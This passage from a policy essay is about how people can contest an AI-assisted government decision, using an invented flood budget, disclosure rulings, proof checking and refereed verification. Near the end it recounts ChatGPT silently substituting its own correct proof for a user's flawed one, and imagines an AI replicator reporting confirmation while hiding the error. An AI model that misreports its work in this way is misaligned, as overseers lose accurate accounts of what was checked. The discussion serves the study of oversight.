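*Alendronate, Etidronate, Risedronate, Raloxifene and Strontium Ranelate for the Primary Prevention* (Stevenson and Wailoo, 2009) reports that eight organisations signed the undertakings and received the model on a disc. They had eight weeks to comment, and four did. But the agreement with Kanis covered only the model. The Sheffield team had used his equations to calculate fracture risks separately and then copied the results into the model, so the consultees still could not check those calculations. By August 2009, NICE was planning to ask Kanis for permission to release the equations as well.

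Servier complained that it could not change some of the model's inputs. Stevenson and Wailoo replied that NICE had to provide the material it held but did not have to create a more flexible model. If that is right, the town's residents could obtain the flood model the minister used but could not make the government build another 19 models to see whether they produced the same results.

Stevenson had also led the team that built the osteoporosis model, so this review of the objections was not independent. It found a few faults, such as a slightly wrong value for bone density, but concluded that they either made little difference or favoured the drugs.

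In a separate appeal, *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence* (2010), the company won a fresh decision because the institute had given inadequate reasons for rejecting its analysis of women at high risk. A new committee then reached the same conclusions as the old one (McConaghie, 2011, *Decision on osteoporosis drug Protelos unchanged, says NICE*).

### Who may ask

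These rulings helped organisations that NICE had invited to take part. Syrett (2010), in *Health technology appraisal and the courts*, compared them with similar cases in Australia and New Zealand. He found that every successful challenge was won on unfair procedure alone. He also found that the courts required disclosure mainly so that affected parties could make informed comments, and were much less interested in helping the wider public understand how the health service sets limits. In Servier's case, for example, Holman held that NICE's reasons had to make sense only to a technically informed reader.

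A court's order therefore depends on what the challenger can already do. Syrett describes a later case in which Bristol-Myers Squibb wanted NICE's modified version of a model the company had written. The court refused because the company could already run its own model with other assumptions.

For the flood plan, the inland town's council would probably have a stronger claim to be given the model than a single resident would, especially if the government had formally consulted the council. A court might also think it enough that a hydrologist can follow the reasons. Under Lazar's stricter publicity requirement, ordinary citizens must be able to tell whether the government is treating them properly.

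### Publishing before anyone asks

NICE had to disclose its models to consultees who asked for them. In May 2017 the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for planning disputes, went further. Environmental groups had challenged permits that officials granted with the help of AERIUS, software that calculates how much nitrogen a farm or road will add to protected natural areas. The court held that the government must publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software fully, in good time and without waiting for a request. Otherwise the software could be a black box to the people affected, and they would be at a disadvantage in court.

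This ruling is among the closest to what the flood plan needs. Permits across the country were based on the same software and assumptions, which campaign groups could contest. But much of AERIUS consists of calculations that specialists chose and can describe. The government could publish an AI flood model's training data, training goal and test results, but not an understandable description of the relationships the model had learned.

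In 2019 the Council of State struck down the nitrogen programme because the government had granted permits that relied on uncertain future improvements to nature. This broke European law on protected areas. The court based its decision on this fault in the policy, not on a mistake in the software.

In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague also required that people be able to verify a system. The case concerned SyRI, which combined government records to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government kept the risk model secret, partly so that people could not change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court found that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, in part because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. Campaign groups and a trade union brought the case, and the ruling stopped the government from using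 the law against anyone. The ruling would be less help in challenging a flood plan based on river levels and population counts, since the plan might not interfere with anyone's private life.

In Houston, teachers could not check scores that put their jobs at risk. The school district used software from SAS to rate teachers by their pupils' test results, and SAS treated the code as a trade secret. An expert for the teachers could not reproduce the scores from the material SAS let them see. In May 2017 a federal judge held that the teachers could take their claim of unfair procedure to trial, although he rejected their argument that the scores were too irrational to use. The district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers because of scores they could not verify, so no court gave a final judgment on the claim.

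The Houston scores resembled a flood budget in that correcting one teacher's score could change the scores of others. The district gave this as a reason for not making corrections promptly. The teachers' legal right does not apply as well to a flood budget, because they relied on the constitutional protection of their own jobs, and since 1915 the US Supreme Court has held that the constitution does not entitle each person to a hearing on a general rule that affects large numbers of people.

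### Rights that legislators have written

European legislators have mostly given rights to individuals. Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind certain automated decisions made about them. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. When such a decision is allowed because of a contract or the person's consent, she can have a human review it, give her view and contest the result.

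In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" requires in a case against the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of a credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how Dun & Bradstreet had used personal data to produce the score. The company could not meet this requirement just by providing a complex formula, but showing how different data would have changed the score might be enough. If a company says the information is a trade secret, it must give it to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

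*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right belongs to people seriously affected by the decision and covers only certain high-risk uses of AI. The Act's list of such uses includes judging who qualifies for public benefits, but not deciding how to divide a flood budget.

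In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier for companies to use solely automated decisions when entering into contracts, and letting organisations refuse some data requests that people make for purposes other than data protection. The second change could affect challengers who use such requests to collect evidence. The Commission also proposed delaying the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restrictions on automated decisions but kept rights to information, human intervention and challenge. None of these measures gives people a right to contest a general policy.

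Older laws are more useful for that. The Aarhus Convention, a treaty that most European countries have joined, lets anyone request environmental information from a public authority without showing a personal interest. That information includes the economic analyses and assumptions behind environmental decisions, which could well cover the discount rate in the flood plan. The Convention has exceptions for matters such as commercial secrets and public security.

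Duties to give reasons can also apply to policies. EU institutions must state the reasons for their legal acts. In the United States, as Brandes explains, a court judges a federal agency on the grounds the agency gave when it acted, not on any it thought of later. The Supreme Court restated this rule in 2020, in a case about ending a programme that protected some 700,000 immigrants from deportation. If the same rule applied to the flood plan, a minister who adopted the coast's recommendation because of the AI analysis could not then defend the decision in court on other grounds.

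### What the government must write down

People can use these rights only if the evidence still exists. Brandes observes that organisations often keep the material they considered and the result, but not how they got from one to the other, such as which rule they applied and with what limits. Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if it is true and a reader with only the record and the items it cites can explain the decision, see how far people may rely on it, reach it again from the same material, and challenge it.

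Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. The answers below are invented for the flood plan and use the 20 models and the 2 per cent discount rate from the earlier example.

| Question | What the record might say |
|---|---|
| What did somebody assert, and who was it? | The flood agency, using its AI system, recommended moving 80 million to the coast |
| Why was the matter not already settled? | Six of 20 equally accurate models favour the town, and people disagree about the discount rate |
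| On what material did the government decide? | Dated files of river levels, land heights and populations, and the exact version of the model |
| Who decided? | The minister, after officials had checked the analysis |
| Under which rule, and how did she apply it? | Save the most lives, after discounting future lives by 2 per cent a year |
| What was the result, and how long does it last? | 80 million for the coast, in this budget only |
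| What does the decision not establish? | That the town is safe, or that every homeowner there should lose a grant |
| What must stay true for the decision to hold? | No private company builds the sea wall first |
| Can somebody reach the decision again? | The ranking, yes; the minister's choice between the models, no |
| Where and on what grounds can people challenge it? | A named tribunal, by a stated date, on the data, the method or the weights |

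Whether a decision can be repeated matters when nobody can follow the AI. A record can still be sufficient if it makes clear that part of the decision rests on judgment and cannot be repeated. It should not present that part as a calculation.

The authority should also write the record at the time it makes the decision, because a reader cannot tell an accurate later account from an excuse. One of Brandes's automatic checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, although whoever writes the record could falsify the time.

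A record can follow the required format and still give a challenger too little. Brandes took three invented records and made 164 copies, each with one defect. A standard format check rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113. It also accepted a record in which the claim, the rule, the limits and the route of challenge were blank. More thorough checks can catch blank answers and contradictions, but only a reader can tell whether an answer is specific enough to use. Nobody can confirm that a record is true from the record alone, so a challenger also needs the cited material or a second record that the government does not control.

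Brandes also put the ten questions to a public database in which online platforms report why they removed or restricted content. The database's format has room for full answers to four of the questions and partial answers to two. It has no place for the other four answers: why the matter was unsettled, what the decision depends on, whether anyone can repeat it, and how to challenge it. Among 25 real reports from 25 platforms, only two addressed any of those four questions in their free text. A language model graded the reports and Brandes checked its grades, so other readers might judge some of them differently. The test shows what official forms can leave out, but it doesn't show that better records lead to better challenges.

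The proposal is easier to extend to policies than most work on individual decisions, because Brandes's examples include a label in a dataset and a change to a clinical trial's registration. But each record covers one decision, and a flood plan depends on many. The developers' choice of training goal would need its own record, made perhaps years before the minister saw a recommendation. A government would probably also need the approach Brandes contrasts with this one, the work on reviewability by Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh, which covers what an organisation should record at every stage from buying a system to investigating its mistakes.

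### Trade secrets, privacy and security

A government can avoid many conflicts over trade secrets by agreeing on access when it buys a system. The Court of Appeal found it surprising that a model the state had paid for might be too confidential to show to consultees. A contract for a flood model, for example, could give challengers the right to an executable copy. This might raise the price or put off some suppliers, but it would be better than learning in court that nobody is allowed to test the plan.

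The Houston judge said that if the supplier still insists on secrecy, it can keep its secret, but the public authority might have to give up the policy. That seems right for dismissing teachers, since a school district has other ways to judge them. It is harder to accept for flood defences if the secret model is the best available and people could die without it. Rawlins's argument for accepting some confidential evidence is strongest in such a case.

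A court could examine the secret material alone, as the Dun & Bradstreet ruling allows. But judges are unlikely to find a modelling mistake without help. The drug's maker and a patients' charity found the mistakes in the dementia model, and both had strong reasons to look. It is usually better to let named experts for each side run the model under a confidentiality undertaking. The experts cannot then tell the residents everything they found, though, so the residents have to trust them, much as they would trust an auditor.

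This cost is acceptable for computer code but not for value weights, which the government can publish without revealing any trade secret.

Privacy matters less for a flood plan than for a benefits decision, but the model might use records of which households include a disabled person. The government could publish totals for each street and let the experts use the full records in a secure room. If the totals and the full records give different results, the experts should be free to report the difference.

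The government's argument in the SyRI case, that people would adapt to a published model, has little force here because residents cannot change the height of a river to get a flood wall. But a detailed map of weak points in existing barriers could help someone damage them, so the government has good reason to restrict it. In each of these conflicts, the government should have to show what harm releasing a particular item would cause, and should not withhold the whole analysis because one map is sensitive.

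### A checklist for the flood plan

The residents need most of this material, and enough time to use it, before the government commits the money. Consultees had 42 days with the dementia model and eight weeks with the osteoporosis model, and these organisations had their own experts.

| What challengers need | What everyone should get | What the government may limit to named experts |
|---|---|---|
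| Notice | A public statement that an AI analysis recommended the move, with the deadline for a challenge | Nothing |
| Decision record | Answers to the ten questions, written when the minister decided | Details of weak points in the barriers |
| Value weights | The discount rate, the training goal and the results at other rates, in plain words | Nothing |
| Data | River levels, land heights, totals for each street and known gaps | Records of individual households |
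| Model | Its version, its past errors for each kind of housing, and a description of how officials tested it | An executable copy with instructions, if it contains trade secrets |
| Calculations made outside the model | A list of every figure that somebody calculated elsewhere and copied in | The confidential equations behind those figures |
| Other models | How many the officials ran, and how many favoured the town | Copies of those models |
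| Help | Enough money for a hydrologist who does not work for the government | Nothing |
| Forum | The name of a body that can suspend or change the plan, and the grounds it will consider | Nothing |

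## Checking a conclusion again without understanding it

Suppose the residents of the inland town get everything on that list, including an executable copy of the flood model and a hydrologist to run it. The hydrologist still cannot follow how the model uses river levels to estimate deaths, so she has to check its conclusion without that understanding.

There are four main ways to recheck a conclusion without understanding it. The table ranks them by how firmly a pass establishes what the check tests for. The order would roughly reverse if they were ranked by how close that is to what the residents care about, which is whether people will drown.

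| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms | Whether the statement means what the policy needs it to mean |
| Running the same code on the same data | The program really does produce the reported result | Whether the data and the method are any good |
| Independent re-analysis by another method | The conclusion does not depend on one method | Faults in the data or assumptions that both methods share |
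| Scoring forecasts against events | The system was accurate in the cases scored | Whether the next case resembles them |

### A proof that a computer has checked

In late October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard certain puzzles are. The standard puzzle of this kind, 3-SAT, has *n* yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions, each involving three of the choices. The task is to find out whether any set of choices meets every condition. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis is that, for some fixed *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, so the number of steps always grows exponentially with *n*.

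Lance Fortnow gives the new bound in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The exponent in OpenAI's algorithm grows like *n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*). Because log log *n* / √(log *n*) shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for any positive constant *c*.

OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check that every line follows from earlier ones. Anyone can run that check without trusting OpenAI or understanding the argument. Two days after the announcement, Fortnow wrote that he had not verified the proof himself, but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was false. This is about as close as any real case comes to the ideal behind the contestability proposal.

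Somebody still has to read the statement that the computer checked. The bound in the Lean version is slightly weaker than the one in OpenAI's paper. Szeider compared the two in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, because the weaker bound is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Checking the statement takes an expert, but it is much less work than following the whole proof, because the statement is far shorter.

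Szeider also worked out when the algorithm does better than trying every combination, which OpenAI's paper does not state. It never does so on a puzzle with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could hold a puzzle that large in its memory. If an official cut the budget for planning ambulance shifts because they took the theorem to mean that hard scheduling problems had become easy, the cut would have no basis, even though the proof is correct.

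The translation into Lean can also go wrong. According to Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), the main issue, more than bugs in Lean, is that people or AI systems may code a theorem incorrectly, so that the computer verifies a different theorem from the one intended. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give examples of a related problem, where the theorem is right but the computer checked a different argument for it.

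In one example, a user gave ChatGPT a true theorem, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The user's proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². (At *x* = 0 the expression equals 1, but those factors give −1.) The user asked ChatGPT to write this proof in Lean. ChatGPT instead found the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned its own valid proof, so the check succeeded even though the user's proof was wrong.

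Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the Lean code requires five and reaches its result by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but take no position on whether the written proof is correct. *FaithSieve* (2026), which is about evaluating mathematical proofs, likewise treats a successful Lean check as insufficient unless the formal statement matches the original claim.

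A minister who has to give reasons for a decision could send a tribunal a machine-checked proof with a plain-language summary. The check would show that the formal statement was true, but not that the summary correctly explained why.

A formal proof could show that the flood plan's budget adds up to 500 million, that the plan uses the same discount rate in every district, or that no other division of the money saves more discounted lives *if the forecasts are right*. No proof can establish the forecasts themselves, such as that the river will rise. Even simple steps in a proof can take a lot of work to formalise. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) describes a step that its author had thought too obvious to mention when presenting the proof on paper, but that was very complicated to express in Lean. AI may reduce this work.

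Within days of the announcement, the refutation also became easier to follow. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted proofs designed for simplicity rather than the best possible bound, and OpenAI arranged for three leading theorists to study the original. Mathematicians have strong reasons to turn an obscure proof into a clear one, but few people have a similar reason to clarify the reasoning behind a flood budget.

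### Running the code again, changing the method, and waiting

Running the same code on the same data catches results that somebody invented, copied wrongly or produced with a different version of the program. It can also catch a supplier that skipped some of the work. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that trains a model for less time than it claims and hands over an approximate result.

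Two computers can run the same program correctly and still get different results. Computers round numbers as they add, so the order of addition matters. On most machines (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. Different chips add in different orders, and a neural network involves a vast number of additions. Arun and colleagues wrote software that fixes the order, but it made a small language model take about 60 per cent longer to train or run. For a flood model, it would take less computation to agree beforehand how large a difference counts as a failure.

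A rerun also reproduces every mistake in the code. The four mistakes in NICE's dementia model would have produced the same wrong figures each time.

Independent re-analysis goes further. A university team could forecast the same floods with a conventional model that solves equations for the movement of water. If both forecasts supported the coast, the town would find it harder to blame the AI's method. If they disagreed, the residents would know that the choice of method mattered, though not which model was right. Analyses can differ enormously without anyone making an arithmetic error, as the successive models of donepezil did. Agreement is weaker evidence when both teams used the same records, as it was for the 20 flood models.

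Scoring forecasts is the only one of the four checks that compares a system's output with what happens. A fifty-year estimate of lives saved can't be scored in time to help, but the government could still require a partial record of the flood model's accuracy. Before each winter, it could publish the model's forecasts of peak levels at 40 river gauges, which would give 200 scores after five winters. It would have to register every forecast in advance, because otherwise the developers could publicise only the accurate ones. A good record would support the river forecasts but would show little about sea level in fifty years or how many people would get out of their homes in time.

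How well these checks carry over from individual decisions to policies depends on how many similar decisions there are and how much money is at stake. A benefits agency makes thousands of similar decisions, so an auditor can measure its error rate from a sample, which is impossible for a single flood budget. But a policy can justify a far more expensive check. Half a million for re-analysis is less than 1 per cent of the 80 million in dispute, whereas nobody would spend that much checking one homeowner's grant.

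### Narrowing a dispute to a single step

All this assumes a checker with nearly as much skill and computing power as the government. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum showed in *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) that a much weaker party can settle a dispute between two strong ones. A client who cannot run a large computation gives it to several servers and trusts none of them. The client is guaranteed to identify the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest.

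If the servers agree, the client accepts their answer. If two of them disagree, there must be a first step that both began in the same state but finished in different states. The referee, who may be the client, finds that step and carries it out herself.

Suppose the flood agency and a university run the same agreed forecasting program on the same data for eight coastal streets. The agency says the wall would save 30 lives in fifty years, and the university says 26. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the wall must save about 27 for the coast to get the money instead of the town, so the difference decides the outcome. To find the source of the disagreement, the referee asks both for their totals for each half of the streets, then repeats the process within a half where they disagree.

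| Round | Streets | Agency's total | University's total | What the referee does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 to 8 | 30 | 26 | Splits the streets in half |
| 1 | 1 to 4 | 14 | 14 | Sets these aside |
| 1 | 5 to 8 | 16 | 12 | Splits these |
| 2 | 5 and 6 | 7 | 7 | Sets these aside |
| 2 | 7 and 8 | 9 | 5 | Splits these |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 3 | Runs the program for this street |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | Sets this aside |

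The agency can't hide a wrong total by lying about the halves, because at least one of the halves it reports must then be wrong, and the university will point to that one. Finding the error takes three rounds for eight streets, ten for 1,024 streets, and about thirty for a computation with a billion steps. For computations in general, the parties commit themselves to each intermediate state by sending a short digital fingerprint of it, so neither can later change what it reported. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and ran it on commercial cloud servers.

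Arun and colleagues adapted the idea to neural networks. Their referee first finds the training step at which two companies' results diverge, then the operation within that step, and repeats only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. Neither the referee nor the companies need to know anything about what the network has learned. The alternative is for one company to supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the program correctly, which takes at least ten thousand times as much computing as the program itself.

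Unlike in a vote, the number of dishonest parties doesn't matter as long as one is honest. One honest university could defeat the agency and five consultancies that repeated its figure. But Arun and colleagues acknowledge that if every party is dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong answer.

The honest party must also be able to reply in time. *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (Teutsch and Reitwießner, 2017) uses the same search in TrueBit, a system for outsourcing computations over the Ethereum network, and a party that misses a deadline loses at once. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) examines a similar system that the Arbitrum network launched in February 2025. Challengers have about a week, in which an honest one may have to send some 60 messages, and an attacker whose false claim got through could steal about $10 billion in assets. A sound challenge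 could fail in the same way if a tribunal gave the town a week to answer each of the agency's submissions.

### Why a flood plan rarely divides into steps

These methods suit a narrow class of problems. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2025) observe in *Refereed Learning* that the methods are meant for fully specified computations that always give the same result and whose inputs the referee can read in full. Adding up streets, applying the discount rate and running a finished model on agreed data all qualify.

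Most policy disputes start before the analysis begins. If the agency used river records from 1950 and the university used records from 1990, they started from different data, so there is no first step at which they diverged. Each may have carried out its own analysis correctly. They may also disagree about whether the last century is a good guide to the next, and a referee cannot settle that by performing the step herself.

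A forum could make more of the dispute divisible by asking both sides to agree on as much of the data and the program as they can, and to list what they still dispute. The search would then settle any disagreement about the calculations, leaving the forum to decide the listed items. Debates between AI systems before a human judge are an attempt to extend the same idea to questions like those on the list.

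Canetti and colleagues extend this approach in another direction, to choosing the more accurate of two models that nobody can look inside. Only cases where the models disagree can show which is more accurate. Two competing helpers report what each model predicts and what is actually true. If their reports conflict, the referee checks only one of the conflicting facts herself, then relies on whichever helper told the truth about it. In the basic version of the problem, the model she picks is very likely to have an error rate at most slightly above the better model's.

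For the flood plan, the facts would come from past floods. The agency's model might imply that a certain street stayed dry in 1998, while the university's implies that it flooded. If the two sides also disagreed about what happened there, the forum could send someone to the local archive to check. This is attractive because the forum might need only one visit to decide which side's account of the other streets to use.

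However, it relies on one side being honest throughout. In a real dispute, the town and the agency might each distort different facts slightly, and catching the agency in one distortion about a street would be no reason to believe everything the town said. The helpers' work can also grow enormously with the size of the problem. The better of two models may still be a bad one, particularly for predicting the sea level in fifty years, since there are no records to check the prediction against.

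### How often somebody has to challenge

A single honest challenger is enough, but only if one comes forward. How often challengers must come forward depends on what someone stands to gain and lose by presenting an unsupported conclusion.

Suppose the author gains *g* if the conclusion survives and loses *L* if somebody exposes it. Let *c* be the chance that somebody challenges the conclusion and *d* the chance that a challenge exposes the fault. The chance of exposure is then *c* × *d*. The author expects to gain (1 − *cd*) × *g* and to lose *cd* × *L*, so an unsupported conclusion stops paying when:

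*c* × *d* > *g* / (*g* + *L*)

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, the chance of exposure has to be above 1/10. If half of all challenges to unsupported conclusions succeed, people must challenge more than one decision in five.

| Chance that a challenge exposes the fault | Share of decisions to challenge if the loss is 9 | Share if the loss is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | More than 11% | More than 22% |
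| 50% | More than 20% | More than 40% |
| 25% | More than 40% | More than 80% |
| 15% | More than 67% | No share is enough |

The bottom row is the main concern when nobody can follow the method. If challengers rarely find faults, even challenging every decision may not deter anyone. Disclosing an executable model and a good decision record makes each challenge more likely to succeed, so fewer are needed.

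The formula favours the government in several ways. It assumes that exposure takes the gain away, but the minister may keep her gain if the sea wall is already half built when the fault is exposed. The chance of exposure then has to be above *g* / *L*, or 1/9. The formula also assumes that whoever gains bears the loss, but a consultant may have retired by the time the fault emerges, and taxpayers may bear the cost. A penalty does not deter someone who believes her own mistaken analysis, although it may make her check it more carefully.

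Selecting one in five decisions at random also works differently for a benefits office than for a flood budget. An office that makes 100,000 decisions a year could draw 20,000 at random. A government that moves 80 million once every few years would do better to arrange a challenge every time and use random selection only for smaller items.

Someone who submits a false result can also arrange a sham challenge. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, study systems in which submitters pay a deposit, and challengers who expose a false result share part of it. Suppose the deposit is 100, challengers share 70 of it and the system destroys the rest. Ten people can each show that the result is false, at a cost of 7 each, but four of them are secretly working with the submitter.

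If only the first challenger wins, and the author can influence the order, one of the author's own four challengers will come first and take the 70. The author's side then loses only 30 of its deposit, and the six honest challengers lose what they spent finding the fault. If all ten share the reward equally, each honest challenger gets 7 and breaks even, while the author's side recovers 28 and loses 72. Lee and colleagues prove that rewarding a single winner cannot reliably protect honest challengers when places in the order are for sale. Even when the order is random, the reward has to grow with the number of challengers.

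Governments don't usually post deposits, but a minister could still welcome a weak challenge from a friendly group and then treat the matter as settled when it fails. To prevent this, a forum should hear other sound challenges after the first one, and public funding should not go only to whoever files first.

### When errors become rare, checking stops paying

Challengers also weigh costs against rewards. Suppose a check costs 1, exposing a fault brings a reward of 20, and a check detects a fault half the time. The expected reward is 20 × 0.5 × the share of conclusions that are faulty, so checking is worthwhile only while more than one conclusion in ten is faulty. If challenges deter people from submitting unsupported conclusions, that share falls and checkers lose interest. Fewer than one in five conclusions may then be challenged, which makes submitting unsupported ones worthwhile again.

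This is a form of the verifier's dilemma, which Teutsch and Reitwießner describe among Ethereum's miners. Miners race to add transactions to a shared record and are supposed to check one another's work without pay. A miner who checks carefully falls behind, while one who doesn't risks building on an invalid entry. Teutsch and Reitwießner attribute a disruption of the Bitcoin network in July 2015 to the same problem.

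This problem is worse for the town's residents than for someone contesting her own benefits decision, who at least keeps whatever she wins. The residents would have to pay the hydrologist even if the hydrologist found no fault, and each of them would benefit from a successful challenge whether or not she had helped to pay for it.

Teutsch and Reitwießner point out that a fee attracts checkers but gives them no reason to check carefully, however large it is. A reward for finding errors does give them a reason, but only if they think there are errors to find. Their system, TrueBit, therefore includes a deliberate error in about one task in a thousand, and whoever reports it wins a jackpot.

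The jackpot has to pay for all the checks that found nothing. If one task in a thousand contains a planted error, a checker who catches every error needs a jackpot worth a thousand checks to break even, and one who misses half needs two thousand. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that the charge for checking would be 5 to 50 times the cost of the task itself, which is tolerable when the task is cheap.

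A government could plant errors more often, because it produces fewer analyses and can employ named auditors instead of anonymous strangers. If one analysis in twenty contained a planted error and auditors found half of them, a reward of 40 times the cost of one check would cover the cost of checking. An official would have to keep the planted errors secret, then withdraw every one before the minister acted on the analysis. The larger weakness is that people can plant only the errors they think of. They could easily plant a wrong discount rate, but not a blind spot about basement flats that nobody has noticed.

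*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes replacing planted errors with a requirement that everyone chosen for a task submit an answer, so that nobody can earn a fee by silently agreeing. Three teams checking the flood plan could each have to submit a sealed forecast before seeing the others'. This seems to suit policy better than a jackpot, because it also produces the independent re-analysis that the forum needs.

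Somebody has to pay these teams, and leaving it to the two places would not be enough. Teutsch and Reitwießner consider letting everyone with a stake in a result bring a checker they trust. They reject this as a general solution because some people who later have to rely on a result may not have existed when the system accepted it. The people who will live on the coast in fifty years are in this position, which is a good argument for a publicly funded checker whose duties include looking after their interests.

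### Three checkers with the same blind spot

If three teams each missed 30 per cent of errors, and their misses were independent, all three would miss the same error only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). Together they would catch 97.3 per cent of errors.

Now suppose that 20 per cent of errors are invisible to all three, perhaps because the teams use the same river records. Each team still misses 30 per cent overall, so it misses an eighth of the errors that are visible. The chance that all three miss a given error is then:

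0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202

Together, the teams miss about 20 per cent, more than seven times as many as before, although each team is just as good as it was. Adding a tenth team that used the same records would make almost no difference.

The effect on deterrence depends on what the author knows. Suppose she gains 1 from an unsupported claim that goes undetected and loses 9 from one that is detected. If checks detect 80 per cent of such claims, checking one decision in eight is enough to deter an author who makes them at random. But an author who knows which errors the checkers cannot see will make only those, and checking will not deter her because her chance of detection is zero.

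This problem is especially serious for AI checkers, because systems trained on much the same data may well miss the same errors, even when different companies built them. But AI checkers are also cheap, which offers a way out of the verifier's dilemma. In the example above, a check costing 0.05 instead of 1 would pay for itself even if only one conclusion in 200 were faulty.

The dispute over the Navier-Stokes proof gives some evidence that an AI model can find a fault in its own maker's work. Bastounis and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra whether a particular step in the written proof matched OpenAI's Lean code. In under three and a half minutes, it reported a mismatch between four derivatives and five and located it in both texts. But the researchers had told it which step to check and that they suspected a mistranslation, and they then traced the difference through the code themselves.

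The faulty factorisation illustrates a risk of using AI to replicate research. ChatGPT repaired the argument it had been asked to transcribe, and the result passed. An AI system asked to reproduce the flood analysis might likewise correct a mistake in the method, obtain a sensible forecast and report that it had confirmed the original analysis, hiding the error that the replication was meant to find. A forum that accepts AI-assisted replication should require a list of every departure from the original, and have a person or a separate program compare the two versions.

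These are single cases from mathematics, chosen by people who were looking for mismatches, so they are weak evidence of how often AI checkers fail, separately or together. A government could measure that for its own checkers by giving them all the same 100 planted errors. If it had three checkers, each missed about 30 errors, and their misses were independent, around three errors would get past all three. If 20 did, buying another checker of the same kind would waste money, and the government should look for one that works from different data.

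## How a forum can decide a dispute it cannot follow

Checkers who work from different data will sometimes reach different answers. If the flood agency's analysis favours the coast and a university's favours the town, a judge or tribunal has to choose between them, usually knowing less about floods than either side. Refereed delegation can find an error in an agreed calculation, but it can't settle which evidence a judge should believe. In a 1976 case about lead in petrol, two American judges gave opposing answers to this problem.

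### Police the procedure or learn the science

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol over five years, to an average of half a gram per gallon. Everyone agreed that lead was poisonous in high doses, but they disputed whether lead from exhausts endangered people who also took in lead from food and old paint. The studies conflicted. One compared seven cities and found no significant link between lead in a city's air and lead in its residents' blood. The EPA relied instead on comparisons within each metropolitan area, where diet and climate varied less, and where people in the city consistently had more lead in their blood than people in the suburbs.

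The lead industry challenged the rule in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. A three-judge panel weighed the studies itself and struck the rule down two to one. The full court reheard the case and, in 1976, upheld the rule five to four. Judges David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, both in the majority, thought the panel had gone too far but disagreed about what it should have done.

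Bazelon thought it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to review scientific evidence. He wanted courts to insist on a procedure that would expose an agency's reasoning to criticism from scientists and the public. He also complained that the EPA's record did not clearly show what steps the agency had followed, so the court had to infer them.

Leventhal replied that this would mean giving up. Judges already learned enough economics or engineering to decide other cases, and here they needed only enough background to see whether the agency had acted rationally. He added that courts had allowed Congress to give agencies broad powers because judges would review how the agencies used them. He wrote that it was "[b]etter no judicial review at all than a charade" that gave a decision the court's approval without a real check.

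Neither answer quite fits the flood model. Bazelon relied on scientists to examine what judges could not, but scientists can't follow this model's method either. Leventhal expected judges to learn the background, but nobody could teach them this method. Scientists can still examine the data and the tests, and a judge can learn to tell a demanding test from an easy one. She would then decide whether the minister had good grounds for relying on the model, which is roughly the question Leventhal wanted judges to ask.

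### How much American courts now leave to agencies

In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the US Supreme Court blocked much of Bazelon's approach by holding that courts generally cannot make agencies follow more procedures than the law requires. Leventhal's approach lasted better. The D.C. Bar, the lawyers' association in Washington, credits him as the main author of requirements that agencies disclose the data behind a rule and answer significant comments on it.

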